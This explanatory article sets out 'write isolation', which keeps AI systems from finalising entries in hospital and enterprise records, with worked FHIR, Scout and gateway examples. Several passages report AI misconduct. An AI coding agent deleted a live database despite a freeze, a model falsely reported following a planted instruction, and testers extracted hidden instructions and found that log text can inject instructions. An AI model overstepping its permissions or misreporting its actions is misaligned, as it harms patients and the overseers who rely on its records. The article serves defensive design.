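# Write isolation: keeping AI from making the final entry in clinical and enterprise records

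## What write isolation is and what it protects

Write isolation is an arrangement in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system can read an organisation's records, summarise them, recommend actions and prepare entries, but has no technical means of making an entry final. An entry becomes final only when an authorised person submits it, or when separate software confirms that person's approval and then writes it. The arrangement matters most in places such as hospitals, insurers and banks, where many people act on a record without meeting whoever made it. AI systems in these places can now fill in an order, a claim decision or a payment and, with the right password, submit it.

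Suppose a hospital patient's blood test shows a potassium level of 2.9 millimoles per litre, below the normal minimum of about 3.5. Too little or too much potassium can fatally disrupt the heart's rhythm. An AI system connected to the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to keep patients' charts and order care, reads the result and proposes a replacement dose of 40 millimoles of potassium chloride by mouth. This is an ordinary dose, but it could be dangerous if the patient's kidneys are failing and no longer clear potassium from the blood.

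The EHR is the hospital's *system of record*. *System of Record*, an entry in an IT management standard from the industry body The Open Group, defines the term as a system that contains or controls authoritative source data. In practice, when two copies of a fact differ, people go by the one in the system of record. For account balances, for example, a bank goes by its ledger rather than a spreadsheet that an analyst exported from it.

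The AI's proposed dose is *advisory output*, meaning a summary, recommendation or draft that has no effect until someone with authority adopts it. *Decision authority* is the recognised power to make an entry final, along with responsibility for that entry. For a potassium order, a physician or another licensed prescriber holds this authority. The *commit*, a term borrowed from databases, is the moment a proposed entry becomes final and takes effect. At that moment, a suggestion on a screen or a stored draft becomes an order for the pharmacy to fill.

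Write isolation applies only to the commit, the step that puts an entry into force. An AI system that saves a draft order in the EHR has written to a database, but the order is not in force.

### Why the final entry matters more than the suggestion

A recommendation usually has one reader, who can ignore it, but many people and systems rely on an order once it is in force. The pharmacist releases the drug, a nurse gives it, the billing system charges for it, and the physician on the next shift takes the order as a sign that a colleague looked at the patient and decided. If the patient comes to harm, a court may treat the same entry as evidence of what the hospital did and when. Some of these steps are automatic, such as when a dispensing cabinet unlocks a drawer for any valid order, however carelessly it was entered.

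Mistakes in a record also spread, because clinicians often copy text from earlier notes into new ones. *Read the Chart, Recommend the Action, Write It Back*, an article from the clinical AI vendor iatroX, describes copied-forward AI content as a more serious form of this problem. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a 2026 chapter for leaders of academic medical centres, says more broadly that when AI systems act instead of advising, failures happen faster, are harder to trace and are more likely to cause downstream harm before anyone notices.

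Correcting a wrong entry often does not undo its consequences. A physician can cancel a potassium order in seconds, but that does not remove a dose the patient has already swallowed. Arun, in *The autonomy dial*, an opinion piece on business systems from October 2026, also distinguishes reversing an action from repairing the harm it did, and would require human authorisation wherever consequences are serious and reversal is hard. *Constraining the Commit Boundary* (2026), a design for AI agents that decide whether two database records describe the same person or thing, is stricter. It sorts operations into reads, reversible writes and irreversible writes, and treats a write as irreversible unless the conditions for reversibility are positively established. By that test, a potassium order is irreversible as soon as a nurse could act on it.

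Write isolation protects the record and everyone who relies on it, but a bad recommendation can still persuade the physician who reads it.

### A name without a standard meaning

"Write isolation" is not an established term. People describe such arrangements as advisory-only, read-only or human-confirmed AI, terms that overlap but are not synonyms. Read-only is stricter than write isolation because a read-only system cannot store even a draft. Human-confirmed can be looser, since it includes an AI system that has the password but waits for a person's click before using it. Only the system's own programming stops it from using the password without the click, so it is not write-isolated.

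Other fields use different terms for similar safeguards. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for how AI agents use business software, calls its default "draft-first". A request to write produces a draft for review unless the operator has switched on automatic execution for a limited period. The default is close to write isolation, but there is no write isolation while automatic execution is on. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (2026), which covers the shared digital models engineers use to design complex systems, quarantines any value that came from an AI. The value can leave quarantine only with a completed review record that includes the reviewer's name, the decision and the date.

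Write isolation is most easily confused with *isolation* in databases, which has long meant that transactions running at the same time do not interfere with one another, so none works from another's unfinished changes. *CoAgent* (2026) applies this sense to several AI agents that share one computing environment. In one of its traces, while one agent is repairing a set of faulty deployments (running copies of a program), another reads a faulty setting and copies it into a new deployment. The fault spreads even though neither agent touches the other's objects. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) uses "write-time isolation" in a third sense, for agent memory that takes in new material only after a task has ended. Write isolation determines who may make a write final, whereas database isolation governs the timing of writes among parties who may all write. A hospital needs both,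 because an AI system that cannot place orders can still base its advice on a chart that someone is halfway through updating.

### Least privilege, separation of duties and the Clark–Wilson model

The idea is much older than the AI systems it now constrains. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out eight design principles for protecting stored information. One of them, *least privilege*, holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Their glossary treats permission to read and permission to write as separate grants. An AI whose job is to recommend a potassium dose needs to read the laboratory results, the medication list and the kidney tests, but it does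 not need permission to order the dose.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a companion principle, which they call separation of privilege and credit to Roger Needham. It holds that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one. Once different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command.

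Accountants had long practised a version of this called *separation of duties*, in which one person enters a payment and another releases it. The rule applies to the individual payment more than to the job. A clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but may not issue a cheque for a voucher that he or she prepared. A computer can enforce this only if it has a record of who prepared each voucher.

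In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought these commercial habits into computer security. They argued that earlier research had served the military's wish to keep secrets and neglected what businesses need most, which is to prevent improper changes to their books. The forerunner of NIST, the US standards agency, held a workshop in response that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* names the three parts of Clark and Wilson's policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction changes data only through a vetted procedure that keeps all the data consistent. For instance, a clerk cannot type a new balance into an account but can post a payment that debits one account and credits another by the same amount.

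Write isolation applies these rules with an AI system permanently in the preparer's role. This simplifies half of the enforcement, because the AI may prepare any entry but release none. It does not ensure that two different people are involved. If a bank clerk asks an AI system to draw up a payment and then approves it, the clerk has in effect done both jobs, so the bank still needs a colleague to release the money. A routine medication order normally needs only one prescriber's decision, so the problem does not arise in the same form.

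### Five levels, from information to autonomous management

How much an AI system may do short of the commit, and past it, is a matter of degree. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, propose a clinical autonomy gradient with five levels, A0 to A4. Applied to the low potassium, the levels work out roughly like this:

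| Level | Liu and Liu's name | What the AI may do | How the order becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the result, the trend and the hospital's guideline | The physician decides and writes the order |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend 40 millimoles by mouth for this patient | The physician decides and writes the order |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Fill in the order, ready for release | The physician approves this order |
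| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Place the order when the case falls within set limits | The AI acts under limits approved in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage the potassium over days, adjusting doses and repeat tests | The AI acts and adapts its plan |

A level describes one task and one action within a particular workflow, so one product can operate at several levels. The system that only recommends potassium doses might route messages to the right clinic without human approval.

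Two of the boundaries matter most. One is between A1 and A2, where the AI starts to prepare actions that a computer can execute. A physician decides at both levels, but the work is different. At A1 the physician has to choose and enter the drug, dose and route, which gives them several chances to notice a concern about the patient's kidneys. At A2 they only have to click once. Liu and Liu therefore require that the authorisation at A2 be explicit, informed and specific to the case. Approving thirty prepared orders with one keystroke hardly meets that standard.

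Between A2 and A3, approval of a rule replaces case-by-case approval. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate this way. Many hospitals, for example, let nurses replace potassium under a standing protocol. The paper calls the permitted region a delegation envelope. An action falls inside only if it passes all four tests, which cover its meaning, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's permission. The AI acts inside the envelope, has to ask at the edge, and must escalate or refrain beyond it. Where software can only estimate whether an action passes the tests, more severe actions require more confidence. A hospital might delegate potassium replacement for patients who have a level between 3.0 and 3.4 and a recent normal kidney test. The patient at 2.9 falls outside the envelope, so the case goes back to the physician.

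Write isolation is not possible past this second boundary, because at A3 no person approves the individual order, so there is no approval to check. Below the boundary, it is possible but depends on the design. A hospital can build A2 so that the AI submits the order itself after the physician clicks to approve it, or so that a separate component submits the order and the AI never holds the credentials. Both designs are labeled A2, but only the second is write-isolated.

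The same label can also mean different things in different schemes. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also runs from A0 to A4, but its A1 already allows an agent to formulate action proposals, and its A4 concerns handing authority to subordinate agents. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), A2 means that the AI recommends and people carry out every step, which is close to Liu and Liu's A1. A contract that promises "A2" without naming the scheme is therefore ambiguous. Liu and Liu's gradient is also a proposal. Their worked cases illustrate the reasoning, but Liu and Liu leave it to independent studies to test whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same system.

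A low level reflects what the AI is permitted to do, not what it is able to do. *Separating Capability from Permission* describes an agent that can carry out whole multistep workflows but that an organisation could still confine to recommendations, and treats this gap as a deliberate governance choice. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* likewise allows for a highly capable system with little delegated authority, and warns against treating more autonomy as better design. According to Kallur, in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the central principle of the association's non-binding October 2026 framework is that AI earns clinical authority through evidence and keeps it through demonstrated performance. On that view, A1 or A2 may be a stage on the way to delegation, whereas Liu and Liu hold that either may remain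 the right level.

### Deciding with advice and accepting a draft

The step from A1 to A2 also changes what the person does. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, draws this distinction for safety-critical engineering, using the structural analysis of an aircraft wing spar as the test case, and it also applies to medicine. In the role Tan calls *assist*, the AI supplies analysis or options, an authorised person produces the decision, and the AI's material stays on file only as labelled advice. In the role Tan calls *adjudicate*, the AI produces a draft that becomes the deliverable only when an authorised person explicitly accepts it, perhaps after revision. For a potassium order, the physician reads a recommendation and writes the order under *assist*, but signs a prepared order under *adjudicate*.

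Tan attaches the same conditions to both. The organisation must record who the person was and what authority they held, the act itself, which contributions came from an AI, and the reasons and evidence behind the decision. Until those arrangements exist, the AI takes no part in that piece of work. The arrangements support a narrow guarantee that no AI-made product goes out without an authorised person's recorded acceptance. This guarantee does not cover whether the product is right. "Human authority does not imply human correctness," Tan writes, and AI help may improve a decision or worsen it, for instance through automation bias, the tendency to scrutinise a machine's output less than it needs.

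An automatic test of the content offers a different kind of assurance because it works the same way every time, however tired the staff are. Tan's wing-spar workflow accepted an AI-generated design program only after it had passed 23 fixed checks, and a hospital could similarly block any potassium order above a maximum dose. But the test is only as good as its written rule, and Tan treats the gap between a written rule and the real requirement as a separate problem. A dose limit that ignores kidney function would allow the 40 millimoles even for a patient whose poor kidney function could make that dose fatal.

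## Read-only access for AI tools

In the strictest form of write isolation, a hospital lets the AI system read the record but not change it or even save a draft. The system can show the physician that the potassium is 2.9 and suggest 40 millimoles by mouth, but the physician must open the order screen and enter the dose by hand. To set this up, the hospital has to decide which identity the software uses, what that identity may read, how many patients it can reach at once, and where its answers appear.

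### A separate identity with read permissions

Before setting permissions, a hospital registers the AI system as a separate application with its own credentials, because permissions attach to an identity. If the AI system logged in with a physician's username and password, the EHR could not distinguish the two and would let the software do whatever the physician may do, including ordering drugs. Separate credentials also let administrators narrow or cancel the software's access without changing anyone else's.

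Hospitals can use two related standards to manage an AI tool's permissions. FHIR defines the format and interface that health software uses to read and write clinical data. SMART on FHIR defines how an outside application gets permission to use that interface. The application requests specific permissions, called *scopes*, from the hospital's authorisation server. The server grants all, some or none of them and issues an access token, a string of characters that the application attaches to every later request. The EHR's interface checks each request against the token's scopes and rejects any request they do not cover.

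Two scopes are enough to show the difference for the patient with low potassium:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| `patient/Observation.rs` | Reading and searching one patient's observations, which include laboratory results |
| `patient/MedicationRequest.c` | Creating a medication order for that patient |

The word before the slash sets whose records the token covers. `patient/` covers a single patient, `user/` covers every patient the logged-in person may see, and `system/` is for software that runs with nobody logged in. The middle part names the kind of data, and the letters after the dot stand for create, read, update, delete and search. An AI system with only the first scope can read the potassium result of 2.9, but if it sends an order for potassium chloride, the server rejects it, regardless of why the model sent it.

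A read-only claim is fairly easy to audit because the auditor can check the scopes the hospital granted for a `c`, `u` or `d` after the dot. The auditor also has to ask about other ways to access the record, since a database password or an older messaging interface would let the software bypass the FHIR check.

If an application has its own identity and may read every chart in the hospital, a clerk who may see only a few charts could use it to read a neighbour's. Security researchers call software in this position a *confused deputy*. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes to prevent this by giving an agent only the permissions that every party in the chain of delegation holds. For example, suppose a physician may read charts and place orders for twenty patients on a ward, the application may read results and medication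 lists throughout the hospital, and the token covers one of those patients. The agent may then read only that patient's results and medication list. It cannot place orders for the physician because the application does not have that permission.

A hospital can go further and keep the AI system away from the live record. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected a language model at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo to a data warehouse that copies the record every 24 hours. The model could call five fixed tools. Four each fetched one kind of data (basic details, laboratory results, bacterial cultures or antibiotics), and the fifth calculated kidney function. The model had no tool for ordering anything, and an error in the warehouse would not have changed the chart. However, the copy can be up to a day old, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a dose that depends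 on the patient's current potassium level.

Reading data through fixed tools did not always make the model's answers correct. Masayoshi and colleagues tested a model on six tasks for eight patients, running each prompt ten times. The model always picked the right tool and did most of the simple lookups perfectly. But when it had to count the days of treatment after blood cultures turned negative, it was wrong in all ten runs for some patients. Once, when the antibiotic data were unavailable, it reported two drugs taken from the example in its instructions.

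The last choice is where the AI's output appears. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) describes a tool for the cardiothoracic intensive care unit that reads notes from the EHR and sends a handover summary to the incoming physician by email or Microsoft Teams. Email keeps the AI's text out of the chart, but clinicians have to leave the EHR, where they work, to read it. The other common choice is a panel beside the chart, which shows the text without storing it in the chart.

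### Scout at Duke Health

The institute's best-documented read-only tool, Scout, takes the second approach. A clinician at Duke Health, a multi-hospital system in North Carolina, opens Scout from a patient's chart in Epic, Duke's EHR, and types a task in plain language. A language model plans the search, calls helper programs that fetch notes, results and medications, and writes an answer with a citation for each claim. Clicking a citation opens the cited note or value.

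Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 2,635 Scout users and 80,465 tasks in 11 months, on the records of 37,002 patients. Most of the users (1,768) started near the end, in the 29 days after Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts on 9 July 2026. These accounts belonged mostly to physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and each person first had to take a course of about 11 minutes. Each task dealt with one patient, and Scout kept no memory between tasks. The product page, *Meet Scout*, lists analysis of whole panels of patients as "coming soon", so the limit to one patient may not last.

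Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment, which puts it near the bottom of Liu and Liu's gradient, at A0. Users' requests move it slightly higher, since about 15% of tasks asked for some kind of evaluation, such as how urgently an emergency patient needed to be seen.

Scout has no published route for writing to the chart. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) describe a data flow that starts with the user's request, takes in all patient data through FHIR, and ends with the answer and its evidence on the user's screen. The institute's *Playbook Appendix of Tools* places the stored outputs of Scout projects on servers that Duke manages. These sources are good evidence of what Scout does, but to prove that it could not write to the chart, Duke would have to show the permissions on Scout's credentials, since software can hold a write permission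 for years without using it.

Duke limits Scout to read-only access but does not apply that rule to all its AI. Another tool, from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, summarises what a patient's record contains about housing, transport and other social needs, and automatically creates a note in Epic by the day after discharge. It did so for 13,491 hospitalisations between November 2025 and March 2026. Physicians and social workers graded ten of these notes and gave average scores between 4.75 and 5 out of 5, but anyone who opens the chart can see the note, including people who never asked for AI output.

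Duke's information security office reviewed Scout from January to April 2026, before its wide release in July. Testers tried to make Scout reveal one patient's data while working on another's, and failed. They found that an early stand-alone version relied on Epic to decide who could see which patient and did not enforce the limit itself, which left it open to the confused deputy problem. They also found that substituting characters exposed more of Scout's hidden instructions than the designers intended, and they wanted logs that someone outside the team could verify. The institute fixed these problems before the release, though several hundred people were already using Scout under a research protocol.

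### What the Scout trial measured and what testing caught

Gao and colleagues had 20 clinicians and other staff in seven specialties prepare structured summaries like those they normally write, such as the history a tumour board needs before discussing a patient. Each person did ten cases in random order, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone. The average time was 9.67 minutes with the EHR alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, or 37.6% less. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very slow cases. The Scout times include waiting for Scout and checking its answers.

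Senior physicians then scored the summaries from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. By the trial's standard, summaries made with Scout were no worse in accuracy or relevance, and they scored 0.84 points higher in completeness. Participants nevertheless rated their own performance slightly lower when they had used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who find the facts themselves know the sources better and so trust the result more.

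The trial tested people who were using Scout and checking its output, so the quality scores do not measure Scout's unchecked text. Participants also stopped the clock before they uploaded their work to a study folder. The 37.6% therefore excludes the time needed to enter a finished summary into a chart, a step that a read-only tool leaves to the user.

In a smaller test of the unchecked text, the researchers compared 187 separate claims from Scout's answers on five patients with the charts and found support for 181. Two of the other six were true but poorly cited, and four came from faults such as using an old note that a newer one contradicted. None was an invention with no related content in the chart.

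The more serious defect appeared later, in April 2026, when clinicians were evaluating a Scout task for writing hospital discharge summaries. Scout sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. In an invented example, a note might say "40 millimoles daily, as 20 in the morning and 20 at night", and adding all three numbers would give 80. According to Yeh and colleagues, the results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. No affected text reached a patient's chart, because the task was still under evaluation. The institute added an instruction to copy medication information word for word and never calculate doses, first to that task and eventually to the instructions that govern every task.

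The reviewers caught this error, and read-only access played no part in that. A tool with permission to save drafts would have produced the same wrong sum, and the same reviewers would have found it. Read-only access would have helped if they had missed the error, because it could then have entered a chart only if a clinician put it there, one patient at a time.

### A query broker and a device gateway

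Other fields have built the same separation by putting an extra component between the AI and the data, partly because reading can also do harm. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) examines teams that search an organisation's logs for signs of an attack. The query language in its example, Microsoft's KQL, is normally read-only. But an AI-written query can still expose private data, run up a large bill by scanning too much, or lead an analyst to the wrong culprit. The logs also contain text that attackers wrote, such as file names and email subjects, which a model might treat as instructions.

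One design uses a broker to check the AI's queries before they run. If an analyst asks which computers have run suspicious scheduled tasks, the AI proposes a search plan, and the system fits it to a query template that the security team has already reviewed. The broker then checks the resulting query for a time limit, a cap on the number of rows, permitted data sources and the analyst's own rights. It can approve, change or reject the query, or pass it to a person. Only the broker's side of the system can run the query, using a read-only identity. The design does not include actions such as disabling an account or cutting a computer off from the network.

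De La Cruz and colleagues propose a design and a plan for evaluating it, but report no results from a working security team. They call for replays of past incidents, staged attacks and a trial alongside analysts before anyone claims that it works in production. But Duke has encountered the cost problem in practice with Scout. A task that searched a patient's entire history had a median cost of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a search of 30 days, and Duke withdrew the "all time" option between May and July 2026.

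Medical devices leave even less room for error, because a write can change what a ventilator does to a patient. Gerlach and Fischer (2026), in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*, built a gateway between AI agents and bedside devices. Through it, an agent can read measurements and alarms and propose changes, such as setting the oxygen that a ventilator delivers to 45%. The gateway checks that the value is within the permitted range, the device data are recent, and policy allows the request. It then returns a result marked as an accepted *dry run*, which changes nothing on the device. Even if a person approves the proposal, the gateway only records the approval.

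Gerlach and Fischer put the property they want into a formula. For every request $q$ that an agent can make and every device $d$,

$$W(q) = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad S_d^{\text{after}}(q) = S_d^{\text{before}}(q)$$

where $W(q)$ is the number of device operations that the request sets off, and $S_d$ is the state of the device. The first condition is the real guarantee. The second works only as a laboratory check, since a patient's heart rate can change while a harmless read is in progress.

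They tested the gateway on a simulated patient monitor and ventilator, and on two software stand-ins for real devices, one written in Python and one in Java, but not on any physical device. Across 12 readable resources and 7 tool calls, including invalid ones, the counter of attempted device operations stayed at zero. The number of requests was small, and the result depends on nobody having tampered with the gateway or the computer it runs on. The gateway's design also supports the result, because the component that communicates with the devices gives the rest of the gateway no function for operating them, and the gateway will not start with a configuration that enables writing.

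### Why an instruction not to write is not isolation

An AI system whose credentials lack write permission cannot use them to change records, whatever the model concludes. It is much easier to give the system ordinary credentials and tell it not to change anything, and it may behave identically for months. But the model considers that instruction along with everything else in front of it, such as the user's goal, an error message, or a sentence in a file, so whether it complies depends on what it concludes.

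In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin publicly described how an AI coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent to leave things alone, but the agent still had working credentials for the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on a development database could not reach a live one.

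A model's report of its own actions cannot replace a barrier either. Gerlach and Fischer gave five models tasks that included a planted instruction for the model to resist. All three times, GPT-4.1 mini gave the correct, harmless answer but then reported that it had followed the planted instruction. These were false alarms, but an operator who relied on such reports could also miss a case where a model did follow the instruction. The gateway's count of zero operations did not depend on the models' reports.

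Instructions are still useful. The one Duke added to fix the dose sums probably prevents many errors, but it governs the content of an answer, where clinicians can look for the remaining mistakes. In May 2026, Duke found a second defect, in which Scout could in rare cases have answered without any supporting evidence. Duke fixed this with an automatic check rather than another instruction. It moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer, so that Scout cannot give an answer without evidence.

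### Where read-only access leaks

Even a tool with no write permission can shape the record, and the most ordinary way is through copy and paste. Of the 80,465 Scout tasks, 11,629 (14.5%) asked for a clinical document or note, such as a discharge summary, a pre-operative assessment, or an overnight assessment and plan for an intensive care patient. *Meet Scout* also advertises that Scout can fill in note templates and registry forms. Yeh and colleagues' task logs end with Scout's answer, so they don't show where this text goes. But a discharge summary is of little use in a side panel that the next physician will never see, so clinicians presumably put much of the text in the chart, after whatever checking they have time for.

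Formally, nothing has gone wrong, because an authorised person made the entry. But someone who pastes in Scout's plan is accepting a draft instead of deciding with advice, and does so without features that a proper drafting system might have, such as labels on AI-written sentences. Pasting may also remove the citations that made the text easy to check. Maryland Neurology's *Documentation Guidelines*, a page of advice for clinicians, warns that Epic marks text pasted from an outside program as copied from outside the chart. This mark helps a little, but does not distinguish an AI's text from a paragraph that the physician typed in a word processor.

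A hospital that wants to manage this has to look at both the tool's permissions and what people do with its output. Duke partly does this by asking anyone who proposes a reusable Scout task to write down what might be done with the result. A task also needs more testing as more people use it, but only the author checks a task that nobody else uses. Of the 752 reusable tasks that users had saved by August 2026, two had gone through approval for the whole health system.

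The second route is software that acts through a person's logged-in session, such as a browser extension or desktop agent that can read the screen, move the pointer and type. If a physician starts such a program with the chart open, it can act in the EHR with all of the physician's permissions. The scopes on the hospital's official AI tool don't restrict this program, because it doesn't use a token. The EHR attributes any order the program places to the physician, and so will anyone who later reads the records. The hospital can block such programs on its computers. It can also require a password again before the EHR accepts an order, which helps as long as the software cannot supply the password too.

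The third route doesn't require anyone to break a rule. If the potassium tool were read-only, the hospital's engineers might still copy its output into a field of the chart called "AI potassium risk", for information. A year later, another team might add a rule that a "high" in that field starts the standing protocol that lets nurses give potassium. The AI's permissions haven't changed, but its output now leads to a dose without a physician's decision in between, and the patient with failing kidneys may be among those who receive it. Tallam makes the more general point that a series of individually permitted steps can add up to a process that no one authorised.

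Whatever the field is called, the AI output in it is no longer advisory once a program acts on it. The hospital therefore needs a list of every rule and interface that reads the field, and has to review that list whenever someone adds one. The engineers who run the AI tool are badly placed to do this because new rules appear in a part of the EHR that they may never open.

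## Drafts and pending orders that wait for a signature

A hospital can let the AI system save its proposal as a draft so that the physician doesn't have to retype it. For the patient with a potassium level of 2.9, the physician opens the chart and finds an order for 40 millimoles of potassium chloride that they can change, sign or delete. The pharmacy should not act on the order until someone signs it. This works only if every program that reads the record can tell a draft from an active order, and if the AI system lacks permission to make a draft active.

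### How FHIR separates a draft from an order

FHIR represents a medication order as a `MedicationRequest` record. Its `intent` field gives the authority behind the request and its `status` field gives the request's stage. Together, they distinguish a draft from an active order. HL7, which publishes FHIR, makes both fields mandatory in *Pattern Request*, its template for orders, and warns that both change the meaning of the rest of the record. The template is part of R5, the current published version of FHIR.

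HL7's *MedicationRequest Intent Codes*, from the November 2026 working version of the next release, defines the values of `intent`. A `proposal` is a suggestion made without authorising anyone to act or committing to see it through. A `plan` adds the intention that something will happen, but still does not authorise others to do it. An `order` is both a demand and an authorisation. An AI system that recommends 40 millimoles of potassium should therefore produce a `proposal`.

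The `status` field usually starts at `draft` and moves to `active` when the authorisation takes effect. Later values mark orders as paused, cancelled or completed. The NHS's *Implementation guidance for populating and consuming the FHIR MedicationRequest resource* treats a draft prescription as work in progress that has not yet gone to the pharmacy.

The intent and status fields are easy to confuse because a half-finished order already has the intent `order`. The potassium order on the physician's screen has the intent `order` and the status `draft`, and a program that checks only the intent will treat it as a real order.

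HL7's *Order Initiation*, part of an unfinished guide to order workflows, forbids systems to change the intent of an existing request, so software cannot turn a proposal into an order by editing it. It must create a new request and link it to the proposal through a field called `basedOn`. Under HL7's *Clinical Practice Guidelines*, software similarly turns a proposal into a plan by copying the proposal, clearing the copy's identifier, changing its intent to plan, setting its status to `draft`, and adding the link. A second operation then files the plan, which lets an application show the draft to a person first. The AI's proposal stays unchanged, so anyone can later compare the proposed dose with the signed one.

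In FHIR, a clinical note is `preliminary` when its content may be incomplete or unverified, and `final` once an appropriate person has verified it as complete. An AI-written discharge summary should stay `preliminary` until a clinician signs it. Programmers can confuse two status fields in the index entry that points to a document. One shows only whether the entry is `current` or out of date, and the other, `docStatus`, shows whether the document is final. An unsigned summary can therefore be both `current` and `preliminary`.

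These fields describe authority but do not enforce it. HL7 leaves each server to restrict who may change a request, and acknowledges that a generic server could let someone alter the patient or the quantity on a completed order. Permission scopes do not supply the missing enforcement either, because an application that may create medication orders can create one that is already `active`.

To let its AI system save drafts and still keep it write-isolated, a hospital therefore needs another rule on the server that rejects any order from the system unless its status is `draft`. The hospital also has to stop the system from changing the status afterwards, most simply by withholding the update permission.

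### What happens when a physician accepts a suggestion

The AI system can also put a draft on the physician's screen without writing to the record. Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Hooks, another HL7 standard, lets an EHR call an outside program for advice at set moments, such as when a physician opens a chart or is about to sign an order. Under version 2.0.1, the current published version, the program returns *cards*. A card may contain only information, or it may offer a suggestion with one or more actions, each of which creates, updates or deletes a record. For the low potassium, the card could show a button labelled "Order potassium chloride 40 mmol by mouth", linked to a complete `MedicationRequest`.

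The EHR applies the action if the physician selects the suggestion. The outside program takes no part in this, so it doesn't need write permission. In the specification's sample request, the EHR gives the program a read-only access token that lasts five minutes. An AI system that works this way is write-isolated as long as nobody has given it other credentials.

Accepting a suggestion does not sign the order. The *CDS Hooks Implementation Guide* from Optum, a large US health services company, describes acceptance as a click that fills the change into the clinician's screen. Ramesh, on the website of the software company Medblocks, compares the place that holds the change to a scratchpad of drafts. The physician can still correct the dose or abandon the order there.

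Besides cards, the same standard lets a program return `systemActions`, which the EHR may apply without showing them to anyone. In HL7's example, a system action updates an order for an MRI scan. The EHR does not have to apply these actions, so a hospital can refuse them altogether or limit them to harmless fields. HL7's *CDSHooks Response*, from the working version of release 3.0.0, still includes both suggestions and `systemActions`. A vendor's assurance that its product uses CDS Hooks therefore does not mean that a person confirms each change, and a buyer should ask how the EHR handles `systemActions`.

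### The potassium order from proposal to pharmacy

The table shows how the order moves through a hospital that stores the AI's proposal as a separate record. FHIR defines the fields and values in the middle column. The last column describes one reasonable policy, which the hospital would have to enforce itself.

| Step | What changes in the record | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends 40 millimoles by mouth | New request with `intent: proposal`, `status: active` and the AI system as `requester` | The AI system |
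| The physician accepts the suggestion | New request with `intent: order`, `status: draft`, the physician as `requester`, and `basedOn` pointing to the proposal | The EHR, on the physician's click |
| The physician lowers the dose to 20 millimoles because of a poor kidney test | The dosage; `status` remains `draft` | The physician, or a pharmacist or nurse preparing the order |
| The physician signs | `status` changes from `draft` to `active`, and `authoredOn` now gives the time of activation | A licensed prescriber |
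| The order goes to the pharmacy | A new task that points to the order; the order itself does not change | The EHR, once the order is active |
| The physician withdraws the order | `status` changes to `cancelled` or `stopped` | A licensed prescriber |

In the first row, the AI's proposal is `active` before anyone has agreed to it because the status describes the proposal itself and means only that the suggestion still stands. A program that looks for active medication requests without checking their intent would count the suggestion as treatment. Checking the intent but not the status is the opposite mistake.

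The change of `requester` in the second row matters because HL7 defines the requester as the party responsible for activating the request, and FHIR permits a device in this field. If the software that copies the proposal also copies the requester, the signed order will list a computer program as the responsible party.

Releasing an order to the pharmacy is a separate step. HL7 recommends that, even when an order is active, systems wait to start work until they receive a task that points to it, a message, or a tag that marks it as ready. This lets the hospital add another check after the signature, for instance by a pharmacist. The hospital can also use this step to catch a kidney result that arrived after the physician signed, although software is better suited than people to detecting that an approval is out of date.

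### Order drafting from Oracle and Epic

Two of the largest EHR makers in the US began selling this kind of drafting in the same week. On 2 February 2026, Oracle (2026) announced that its Clinical AI Agent, which already drafted notes from the conversation during an appointment, could now draft orders too, including laboratory tests, imaging, new prescriptions and refills. The software bases these orders on the conversation, the patient's earlier orders, the physician's saved favourites and the organisation's preferences. The physician then reviews and approves them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent*.

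Oracle has since extended the approach to billing. HLTH's *Oracle Health Expands Clinical AI Agent With Automated Coding* (August 2026) reports that the agent recommends charge codes for a visit, which the clinician can review and confirm before submission. Oracle's product page lists drafting notes and orders among the agent's current abilities, but describes requesting prior authorisation from insurers and tracking readiness for discharge as planned.

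Two days after Oracle's announcement, Epic released AI Charting, which drafts the visit note and queues orders from the conversation. TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* reported that seven organisations were already using it. It will likely reach many more, because Epic's EHR ran in more than 42% of US acute care hospitals in 2024. Corey Miller, a vice president of research and development at Epic, told Healthcare Dive that providers must review the draft notes and suggested orders before the orders go through.

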